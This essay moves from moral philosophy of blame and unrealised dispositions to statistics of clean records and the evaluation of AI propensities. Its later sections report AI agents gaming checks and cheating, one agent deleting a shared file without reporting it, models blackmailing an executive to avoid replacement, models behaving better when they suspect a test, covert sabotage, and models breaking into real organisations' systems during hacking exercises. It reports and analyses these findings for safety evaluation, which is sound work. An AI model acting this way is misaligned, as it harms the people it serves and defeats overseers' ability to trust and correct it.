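Now suppose the truck drives off, Georg has a clear shot, and he decides not to take it. He was still 99% likely to fire, so he would deserve 99 units of blame for a murder he chose not to commit. Zimmerman could say that the 99 units apply only until Georg chooses. But Georg would then have been almost as blameworthy as a murderer a moment earlier, and would have cleared himself simply by not shooting. Hanna finds this absurd, especially when the probability is low. A man with a 2% chance of shooting someone would deserve 2 units of blame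 until he walked past without shooting.

Probabilities do not remove luck either, as Hartman observes. If George deserves 100 units of blame for a murder he committed, and Georg deserves 99 for one he had a 99% probability of committing, the truck has reduced Georg's blame by one unit. If the probability had been 60%, it would have reduced his blame by 40. Georg does deserve serious blame for planning to kill someone, but this is blame for something he did.

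### Whether unequal blame is unfair

Zimmerman once suggested that it would be unfair to blame someone who collaborated with the Nazis more than someone who would have done so in the same circumstances, because the difference between them was beyond their control. Hanna replies that we can judge both by the same standard, namely what they freely did with the choices they had. It may be a pity that they faced different choices, but not every difference in opportunity is unfair. If you walk past a drowning baby and I never do, you have a chance to be a hero that I lack, but nobody has treated me unfairly.

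Philip Swenson (2022) tries to show that such opportunities can be fair even though they are unequal. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, Alice meets a drowning child and has a 90% chance of completing a rescue. She would deserve 10 units of praise if she rescued the child and 90 units of blame if she did not. Her expected score is therefore

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

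Claire, who meets nobody on her walk, also has an expected score of zero. Alice gets more praise because she saved the child, but meeting him did not raise her expected score.

The calculation works only if praise and blame balance in the right way. Someone with a 90% chance of joining in a regime's crimes, for example, would have to deserve 90 units of praise for refusing but only 10 units of blame for joining in. That seems reasonable for a frightened clerk who finds it very hard to refuse, but it is much too lenient towards a man who is likely to join in because he would enjoy it.

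### Judging character without assigning blame

The second judge's willingness to take a bribe is a bad fact about him now, and we can say so without blaming him for taking one. Enoch and Marmor themselves say that it may be morally bad that Frank is greedy, even if nobody is to blame for it. Zimmerman similarly distinguishes being reprehensible from being blameworthy, and allows luck to affect the first. So even the defenders of equal blame agree that calling someone's character bad is different from saying that they deserve blame. Hanna similarly says that if someone emigrated before she could collaborate with the Nazis, her readiness to defer to authority may reflect badly on her, but it does not make her as culpable as a collaborator.

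On the character view, which Khoury describes, people are fundamentally responsible for their characters, so the two judges are equally blameworthy because they are equally corrupt. This view has the advantage of not depending on remote possibilities. But it makes people blameworthy for traits they may never have been able to control, and it implies that taking the bribe does not make the first judge any more blameworthy. The person who lost a case because of that bribe would disagree, since he has a complaint against only the first judge.

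We sometimes seem to blame people for what they are like. Nagel notes that we condemn an envious man even if he congratulates his rivals warmly and does nothing to harm them. But the envious man has felt envy, so his envy is already part of his record, whereas the second judge may never have felt any desire for a bribe. We can therefore blame people for bad feelings, if we think they deserve it, without blaming them for dispositions that have never shown even in their feelings.

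Hartman argues that it makes no sense to blame someone for what they would have done. In one example, Charles enjoys gambling and has never been reckless, but he would gamble away the family's savings if he lost his job. His wife, Jan, somehow knows this and resents him for it. Hartman holds that blame is a protest against an attitude implicit in what someone has done. Charles has not gambled away the savings, does not intend to, and thinks it would be wrong. Hartman concludes that Charles has nothing to apologise for and is not blameworthy.

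Enoch and Marmor would reject the last step, because they think someone can deserve blame even when expressing it would be pointless. But the example suggests that Jan could reasonably tell Charles what she knows and ask him to put the savings in a joint account that needs both signatures. If he refused for no good reason, she could blame him for that. Similarly, if the second judge discovers that he is corruptible, he has a reason to avoid cases in which someone might try to bribe him. People can deserve blame for how they deal with a disposition, even if they do not deserve it for having one.

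### Credit for misdeeds not committed

Zimmerman remarks that someone like Georg should not congratulate himself when luck kept him from committing murder. Hanna agrees that Georg deserves no credit, only less blame than a murderer. In practice, people may take credit for not committing misdeeds that they merely had the chance to commit. *Inventing racist roads not taken* (Effron, Miller and Monin, 2012) reports six experiments on this with white participants.

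In the first three, some participants could point to racist things they might have done in an earlier task but had not. These participants felt they had more evidence of their own virtue, showed less racial sensitivity afterwards, and were more likely to express preferences about jobs and money that favoured white people over black people. Effron, Epstude and Roese (2024), in *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency*, describe one such opportunity, which was to accuse a clearly innocent black suspect. No participant took it. Declining to do something that nobody else did either is very weak evidence of character, though passing up a real temptation can be good evidence.

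The other three experiments tested whether people exaggerate such opportunities when they need them. The researchers made some participants feel less secure about being non-racist, and these participants remembered the earlier task as having offered more chances to act in a racist way. In one experiment they overestimated how many black people they had encountered, and in the other two they exaggerated how stereotypically black particular people had looked. *The unhealthy road not taken* (Effron, Monin and Miller, 2013) reports similar effects in dieters, who had weaker intentions to lose weight after thinking about unhealthy alternatives to what they had done.

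There do not seem to be any independent replications of the six 2012 experiments. In a related 2001 experiment by Monin and Miller, participants who had chosen a black woman for one hypothetical job were more willing to prefer a white man for the next. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, lists one attempt to repeat that work, *Licensing via Credentials* by Xiao and colleagues (2024), which found no consistent effect. Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Revisiting moral licensing* describes the wider literature as mixed and affected by substantial publication bias, meaning that studies finding an effect were more likely to be published. The 2012 experiments concern misdeeds avoided rather than good deeds done, so the failed replication does not refute them, but it makes their effects on later behaviour less certain.

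People also hold imagined misdeeds against others. In a 2005 study that Effron, Epstude and Roese describe, participants watched a boy decline to cheat on a test. Only those who thought he knew about a hidden camera judged him less moral than the average boy, apparently because they assumed he would have cheated without it. His knowing about the camera makes his refusal to cheat much weaker evidence that he is honest, but it is not evidence that he is dishonest.

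## What a record of behaviour shows about a dangerous tendency

The boy who knew about the hidden camera behaved as an honest boy would have, but a careful cheat would have done the same. Many clean records are ambiguous in this way. Suppose one husband would turn violent if his wife left him and another never would, and both wives stay. The two men have the same record, and another thirty years of marriage would not help anyone tell them apart. Philosophers say that a clean record underdetermines whether someone is dangerous, because it fits both a safe person and a dangerous one who has never been in a situation where he would do harm.

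We can still learn something from a record of behaviour, because the situations that would trigger a dangerous tendency do sometimes arise. We learn less from good conduct the more likely it is that a dangerous person would have behaved just as well.

### How far good conduct moves the odds

Suppose that one in ten people who apply to work in a hospital pharmacy would steal opioids if they thought they could get away with it. The pharmacy hires Nadia. Before she starts, the odds that she is a potential thief are 1 to 9. Her manager can revise them with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities:

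*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if she is a potential thief ÷ chance of the evidence if she is not)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the evidence makes hardly any difference.

On an ordinary shift, Nadia works beside a colleague, and somebody counts the stock at the end. Suppose nothing is missing after 99.9% of a potential thief's ordinary shifts and 99.99% of anyone else's. Then one night Nadia is alone with an open cabinet and believes nobody could trace a missing box. On a night like this, a potential thief would take something 80% of the time, and anyone else 1% of the time. Each row below starts again from the original 10%.

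| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Nadia is a potential thief |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary shifts, nothing missing | 0.835 | 8.5% |
| One unwatched night, nothing missing | 0.202 | 2.2% |
| Three unwatched nights, nothing missing | 0.008 | 0.09% |
| One unwatched night, she takes a box | 80 | 90% |

A year of ordinary shifts barely changes the manager's opinion. Nearly 1,800 ordinary shifts, or about nine years' work, would provide as much evidence as one unwatched night. If potential thieves never stole while colleagues were around, the ratio for ordinary shifts would be exactly 1, and even a career of them would leave the probability at 10%.

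The figure for three nights is too optimistic because it treats the nights as independent. If Nadia left the cabinet alone the first time because she had nobody to sell the drugs to, she would probably leave it alone the next two times for the same reason. And if she suspects the open cabinet is a trap, the night is no better as evidence than an ordinary shift, which is a serious problem for anyone who stages such tests.

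### No cases in a thousand trials

Sometimes there is no record of anything ever going wrong, and we want to know how often it still could. Suppose that each trial has the same chance *p* of going wrong and that the trials are independent. The chance that all of *n* trials go well is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, we rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest value left is the one for which

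(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%, but we cannot conclude that it is zero.

A ceiling of 0.3% on the failure rate may be good enough for something that happens a few times a year, but it is much less comforting for an AI system. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluators typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions every day. At a rate of 0.3%, a billion uses would produce 3 million failures. A developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the model fails no more than once per billion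 uses on average.

The rule also assumes that the circumstances of the trials resemble those in which people will rely on the result. Suppose another pharmacy assistant, Oscar, steals on 80% of the shifts when he is alone with an open cabinet, and never otherwise. If such shifts make up one in 10,000, he has a 92% chance of getting through 1,000 shifts without stealing. His overall rate is 0.008%, well below the ceiling of 0.3%, so the rule is correct here. But if the hospital moves him to a job where he is always alone with an open cabinet, his rate rises to 80%. Oscar has not changed, but his 1,000 clean shifts put no useful limit on how often he would steal in the new job.

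### Predicting violence

Courts, parole boards and psychiatric hospitals often have to decide whether someone is likely to be violent. Many use risk assessment instruments, which score people on factors such as past offences, age and drug use. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues reviewed the predictive accuracy of these instruments in the *BMJ*, covering 73 samples with 24,827 people from 13 countries. About 24% of these people offended again over an average of about four years.

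The instruments designed to predict violence had a typical area under the curve (AUC) of 0.72. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to be violent has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The instruments rated about 92% of those who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but also 64% of everyone else. In the median sample, 41% of people rated moderate or high risk went on to commit violence, and 91% of those rated low risk did not.

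These last two figures depend heavily on the base rate, the share of the whole group who will be violent. The table applies the same instrument, with the same 92% and 64%, to three groups of 1,000 people.

| Base rate | Rated risky, later violent | Rated risky, not violent | Share of those rated risky who are later violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 304 | 429 | 41% |
| 10% | 92 | 576 | 14% |
| 1% | 9 | 634 | 1.4% |

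If a court locked up everyone the instrument rated as risky, it would detain about two people for each violent one in the first group and about 70 in the last. In the last group, almost everyone rated low risk would not be violent, but neither would 99% of the whole group. Predicting that nobody will be violent would therefore be nearly as accurate as the low risk ratings.

Newer evidence is no more encouraging. In 2022 Fazel and other researchers reviewed 36 studies of instruments used in sentencing, with almost 600,000 participants. In independent studies of more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Smaller studies, and those co-written by the instrument's developers, tended to report better results. Most of the studies did not report false positive rates.

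A false positive in these studies is someone whom the instrument rated as risky and who then committed no recorded violence. He may still have had a violent disposition but never met an occasion for it, or a strict probation officer may have kept him away from drink. Some violence also never comes to the attention of the police. The studies therefore measure how well the instruments predict recorded acts, and nobody knows how well the instruments identify dispositions. Even so, many of the 576 people in the middle row would presumably never hurt anybody under any likely circumstances.

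### Reading too much into one act

A clean record can make an observer too confident that someone is safe. People also make the opposite mistake and infer a lasting disposition from an act that the situation explains. Edward Jones and Victor Harris demonstrated this in 1967 by asking American students to read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba and estimate the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him). They told some students that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that the side had been assigned.

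| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Somebody assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If the students had thought an assigned essay was no evidence of its writer's beliefs, the two averages in the bottom row would have been about the same. Instead, they differed by half as much as when writers chose their position. A difference that large is hard to justify, though some difference may be reasonable, since a writer who had to defend a government she hated might have written a weaker essay.

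We can avoid this mistake by using likelihood ratios. In the version of Milgram's experiment in which participants heard the learner protesting from the next room, 25 of the 40 gave the strongest shock. Suppose that a sadist would certainly have done so, and that the participants were ordinary people. A man's obedience then has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.625, or 1.6, which makes it very weak evidence that he is a sadist. When participants could choose the voltage themselves, only 1 in 40 gave the strongest shock, so the ratio for the same act is 40. We learn much more about a person from an act when few others would have done it in that situation.

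### Scales for the tendencies of AI systems

People who evaluate AI systems usually call a system's tendency to behave in a certain way its propensity. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its capabilities. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which is voluntary for companies that develop such models, also treats propensities as a source of systemic risk in their own right. Its examples include seeking power, resisting changes to goals and colluding with other AI systems. Companies that sign the Code agree to evaluate their models for such risks, but the Code does not provide a scale for measuring propensities.

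Evaluators have mostly reported a simple rate, such as the share of test questions on which a model showed a bias. A rate like this depends on which situations the test happens to include, just as the comparison between the clerks Clara and Edwin depended on how many large temptations were on the list. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, try to separate the model's tendency from the demands of each question. They start from a standard formula in educational testing, in which the chance that someone answers a question correctly is

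*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the person's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability always helps. With a propensity, both too much and too little can lead to failure, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves together:

*P* = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)).

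Now θ is the strength of the propensity, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band within which a model is likely to succeed. The factor *A* makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. An adjustment to *a* makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance close to one half at the limits.

One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A reckless agent would choose the 1% chance of $500, and a very cautious one would take the $10. On a scale from −3 (strongly risk-seeking) to +3 (strongly risk-averse), the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. If *a* is 1 before the adjustment, the formula gives a success rate of 100% for an agent at −1, 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2.

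To estimate a model's propensity, the researchers give it about 250 easy questions with different bands and find the value of θ that would make its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. This is called maximum likelihood estimation. In symbols, they choose θ to maximise

Σ [*y* log *P*(θ) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *P*(θ))],

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, if a model usually fails questions whose bands stop at 0 but passes those whose bands extend to 1, the estimate will be somewhere between 0 and 1.

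Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve language models on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They ran each model without special instructions, then told it, in seven prompts, to show the propensity to a given degree between −3 and +3. For most combinations of model and propensity, the estimates correlated with the prompted degrees at 0.9 or more. Exceptions included Nemotron on introversion, with a correlation of 0.12. Without special instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk avoidance, close to the reckless end of the scale.

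The scores closely match the prompts, which suggests that the scale measures something. But a model told to be reckless is like a student writing an assigned essay. Its score then shows more about how readily it follows instructions than about any recklessness of its own. Its scores without instructions are better evidence of what it is like by default.

To find out whether propensities help with prediction, the researchers trained a program to forecast which questions a model would get right. They used six existing tests, including the American law school and college entrance exams, and a partly different group of twelve models. One version of the program used ratings of the abilities each question required. Another added ratings of how far the question called on three of the propensities. On tests the program had not seen in training, the added ratings raised the AUC by 0.019 on average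 and helped for 10 of the 12 models. On questions from tests it had already seen, they raised it by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The gain on unseen tests is small, but evaluators most need help with new situations. Exam questions leave little room for personality, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and in dealings with other agents.

None of the four propensities is especially dangerous. In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues released *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, with scales for 28 propensities drawn from research on people, including the need for power, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They used a language model to write 8,376 questions, and a second model then judged the band for each question without seeing the intended one. It chose exactly the same limits for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level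 at both ends for 83.2%. For psychopathy, the limits matched exactly only 6.2% of the time. Romero and colleagues note that this tests only whether the questions are consistent with the scales. They have not yet used the battery to measure any AI system, so nobody knows whether a high psychopathy score would predict harmful conduct by a language model.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened

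Scales like these work best for tendencies that show up in a reasonable number of answers. A tendency that appears once in 100,000 uses will probably not appear in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures by looking for near misses. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 99 times and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues call a query's chance of producing the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. They can estimate it by running the query hundreds of times or, for a particular answer, calculate it directly from the model.

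This is an advantage over evidence about people, because nobody can put the same man through the same quarrel 500 times with no memory of the earlier ones. It also provides a separate chance for each fully described case, which the proportion account of dispositions requires. Even if each of a million queries has only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

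The most dangerous queries are usually rare, so Jones and colleagues estimate how bad the worst ones are likely to be in a larger sample. They rely on extreme value theory, the statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a shorter history of floods. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. For large *n*, they find that it often follows the pattern

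−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ,

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten worst queries in the test. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻³. Making the sample ten times larger has reduced the exponent from 4 to 3, a factor of three quarters. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be 2.25 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would produce the harmful answer about 2% of the time, though no query in the test did so more than 0.1% of the time.

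The researchers tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average query. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many roles and personalities and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. Where no role in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, the forecasts were off by 14 points.

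A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer who knows that a failure is likely within the first million uses can act in advance. The deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, so the method's accuracy over billions of queries is unknown. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries would be of the same kind as those in the test. The method can therefore find rare failures in circumstances like those tested, but it would not have helped with Oscar's move to the night job.

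### How often AI agents cheat

Some bad tendencies are common enough to count directly. One is reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the check on its work, or breaks a rule, instead of doing the task properly. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models that includes the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

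*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the percentage of runs in which AI agents cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

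The differences between the highest and lowest rates are far too big to be chance, but the low rates themselves are uncertain. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If there was one variant per scenario, each model had 125 runs, and a model that never cheated in them could still have a true rate of up to 2.4%. If repeats of a scenario always turned out the same way, the 125 runs would give no more information than 25 independent runs, and the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

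A count can also be too low because evaluators missed some of the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that they usually rely on people or language models to detect it, and that both can be unreliable. If they catch only half the cases, the upper bound from the rule of three doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. Efroni therefore plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that training may simply have taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. This is less likely for Gray Swan's figures because it keeps its test items private.

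It can also be unclear which tendency an act reveals. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told an earlier Astra model that it was being tested on its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking, it used the program in none of five attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate under the new instructions could still be as high as 45%, but the 20 earlier attempts imply a rate of at least 86% under the old ones, so the definition clearly made a difference. The model may have counted the program as part of its ability, in which case its behaviour in the first test is weaker evidence of a willingness to cheat than it seemed.

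An agent's low rate of cheating when working alone may not hold when it works in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

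Seeing a teammate cheat may have revealed a tendency the agents already had, or it may have created one, as the fire may have made the ship's steward brave. Vaid also gave agents a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The effect outlasted the situation that produced it, which suggests that the experience changed the agents' dispositions, at least for a while. But all of them must already have been disposed to change in this way, and a company that plans to run agents in teams needs to know that before it relies on how they behave alone.

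## Staged tests and agents that recognise them

Staging a circumstance is the most direct way to find out what someone would do in it, and may be the only way if the circumstance is rare. A company that plans to run AI agents in teams can first put them in a team and watch. Nadia's manager can arrange a night when she is alone with an open cabinet rather than wait for one to happen. But the staging may create a tendency that was not there before, and people may behave differently if they realise it is a test.

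### Entrapment

When a defendant says government agents talked him into a crime, courts have to ask whether the test created the tendency it found. A leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). In February 1984 Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines with photographs of nude boys from a bookshop. This was legal at the time, and he testified that he had expected pictures of adults. Within three months a new law made it a crime to receive sexually explicit pictures of children by post, and postal inspectors then found his name on the bookshop's mailing list.

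From January 1985, two government agencies wrote to Jacobson in the names of five invented organisations and an invented pen pal. They sent him questionnaires about his tastes and letters attacking censorship. After 26 months, they twice offered him illegal material. He ordered some both times, and agents arrested him after delivering the second order. In his house they found the two old magazines and what the government had sent him, but nothing else of the kind.

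A jury convicted Jacobson, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. The majority held that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a defendant was disposed to commit the crime before government agents first approached him. It accepted that Jacobson had become disposed to break the law by May 1987, but the government had not proved that this disposition arose independently of its own letters. An undercover agent may still offer to sell someone drugs and arrest them for accepting. Someone who accepts promptly was very probably ready to buy beforehand.

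The ruling was only that nobody had proved Jacobson had the disposition in 1984, so he may have had it. He must also have been open to persuasion by such letters, since many people would have thrown them away. But someone open to such a change, like the ship's steward before the fire, does not yet have the disposition.

In her dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued that courts should look at the defendant's disposition just before agents first suggest the crime, rather than before they first contact him. The early letters had suggested nothing illegal, and Jacobson could have ignored them. She feared that every bribe-taker would now claim that hearing the sum offered had given him the disposition to accept it. Nobody can be tempted without learning what the temptation is, but telling an official how much money he could have is different from spending two years telling a man that he has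 a right to something illegal.

Some judges and law reformers have preferred a test that ignores the defendant's disposition. According to Chan Robles, an online law library, the test is whether the agents' methods created a substantial risk that the person they tempted would offend. It has the same logic as a likelihood ratio. In one earlier case, an agent pretended to be in drug withdrawal and begged the defendant to help him get drugs. Many people with no interest in dealing drugs might have given in, so the defendant's giving in was weak evidence that he was disposed to deal.

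### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of staged tests on 16 AI models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an agent that handled email for a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace Alex that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers closed off ways of stopping Kyle other than blackmail, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable.

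In one version they also gave the model a goal, serving American interests, which the firm was about to abandon. In another they kept the threat of replacement but gave the model no goal, and the emails said that its successor would have the same priorities. For five of the models, the table gives the share of 100 runs in which each resorted to blackmail.

| Model | Conflicting goal and threat | Threat only |
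|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |

No model blackmailed anyone in a control version with neither the threat nor the conflict. The experiments therefore showed a readiness to blackmail people under pressure when there seemed to be no other way out, rather than a general readiness to do so.

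The two columns also help to show how much the researchers contributed to each model's behaviour. GPT-4.1 needed the goal they had supplied, while Claude Opus 4 usually needed only the threat. The researchers arguably planted GPT-4.1's motive, but businesses also give their AI agents goals and need to know what the agents might do to pursue them, whoever is to blame. Courts in entrapment cases consider the time before the government's approach because they have to decide whom to punish. Someone deciding whether to use a model is more interested in which approaches would change its behaviour.

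Later experimenters have tried to prompt the agent less. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) staged a case in which an agent at an AI company finds that the company is misreporting a safety result. Another AI system played the human colleagues and was instructed never to hint at telling outsiders. Six of the 13 models tested never sent out confidential information themselves, and the model that did so most often did it in 3 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 had done so at higher rates in earlier drafts of the case with a more active human colleague, so those drafts partly measured the colleague's influence.

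### Recognising a test

Suppose a model would blackmail an executive if it believed the threat was real, but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Its suspicion may act as a mask, which blocks the behaviour but leaves the disposition in place, like packing material that appears around a fragile glass only when an engineer is about to strike it. Or it may act as a fink, which removes the disposition, so that the model is safe while the test lasts.

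The difference between a mask and a fink matters to anyone who looks inside the model, because a masked tendency is still present during the test, whereas a fink removes it. A simpler description may sometimes be better than either. If the tendency is to respond to threats the model believes are real, a threat it recognises as fake doesn't supply the stimulus. A fire drill shows very little about who is brave if everybody knows it is a drill. In all these cases, an evaluator who sees good behaviour has learned little about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

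Anthropic looked for this effect by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. In 500 runs of the blackmail scenario, the model classified 107 as real use and 324 as tests, and gave no verdict on the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called tests. The combined rate for these two groups is about 19%, so an evaluator who reported only that figure would have understated the rate in the runs the model called real by about two thirds.

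These figures do not prove that recognising a test made the model behave better. The model itself classified the runs as tests or real, and it may have called some of them real because it was already heading towards blackmail. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what causes its actions. To establish causation, researchers have to change whether the model recognises the test and see whether its behaviour changes too.

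In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tested OpenAI's o3 model after training it to reason about written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. Across 26 tests not used in training, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote that they were being tested, and the paper reporting the study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, says this awareness may explain part of the fall. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often the models acted covertly.

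Suppose that o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test, and that training did not change how it behaved otherwise. For greater awareness alone to explain the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, training would have had to make unrecognised tests about 32 times rarer. That would be a very large change, so the training probably improved the model's behaviour as well. Nobody can work out exactly how much each contributed without knowing which tests the model recognised.

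In 2026 researchers have more often interfered directly with a model's recognition that it is being tested, by finding a pattern of internal activity that goes with being tested and suppressing it while the model runs. Lynch and colleagues report that this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. A forum post by Ivanov quotes Anthropic's technical report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in which suppressing one such pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Random changes had much smaller effects, which makes it less likely that the increase came from damage to the model.

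Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was therefore partly a product of the test. But 7% is far below the rates of most of the 2025 models, so the newer model seems less inclined to blackmail people, unless the suppression was very incomplete.

### What a model leaves unsaid

Evaluators used to hope they could tell from a model's reasoning whether it had recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models that anyone can download. A simple program could use each model's internal activity to tell test questions from real users' questions, with an AUC above 0.7 for every model (0.5 is chance). But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions showed no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. The test questions also differed from the users' questions in topic and style,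 which may have made them easier for the program to tell apart.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, deliberately trained models to behave differently in tests by giving them a harmless habit of annotating computer code. After they removed every mention of testing that they could detect from one model's reasoning, it still showed the habit 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points. A lack of any mention of testing in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed a test.

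Models that often mention being tested are also harder to assess. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model did this too often for the results to be reliable. Bharadwaj summarises research by the AI company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that newer downloadable models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their safety scores.

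Recognising a test does not always have a large or consistent effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 study in which adding or removing remarks about testing hardly changed the answers of downloadable models. Lynch and colleagues staged a case in which an agent objects to an experiment at an AI company, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It sabotaged 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and 4 of the 8 in which it did not. With so few runs we can't tell whether suspicion made a difference, but it clearly did not make the model behave well.

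A model's behaviour may depend as much on what it thinks a test is for as on whether it notices the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with requests when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. This may explain why suspicion made Claude Opus 4 less likely to blackmail Kyle, since a model that suspects such a test will probably conclude that its conduct is being tested. In a test of skill, believing that the situation isn't real could make misconduct more likely.

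### Exercises that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can hack by asking it to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text. In four of these exercises, all built by the same outside partner, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected to the internet. The models then broke into systems belonging to real organisations.

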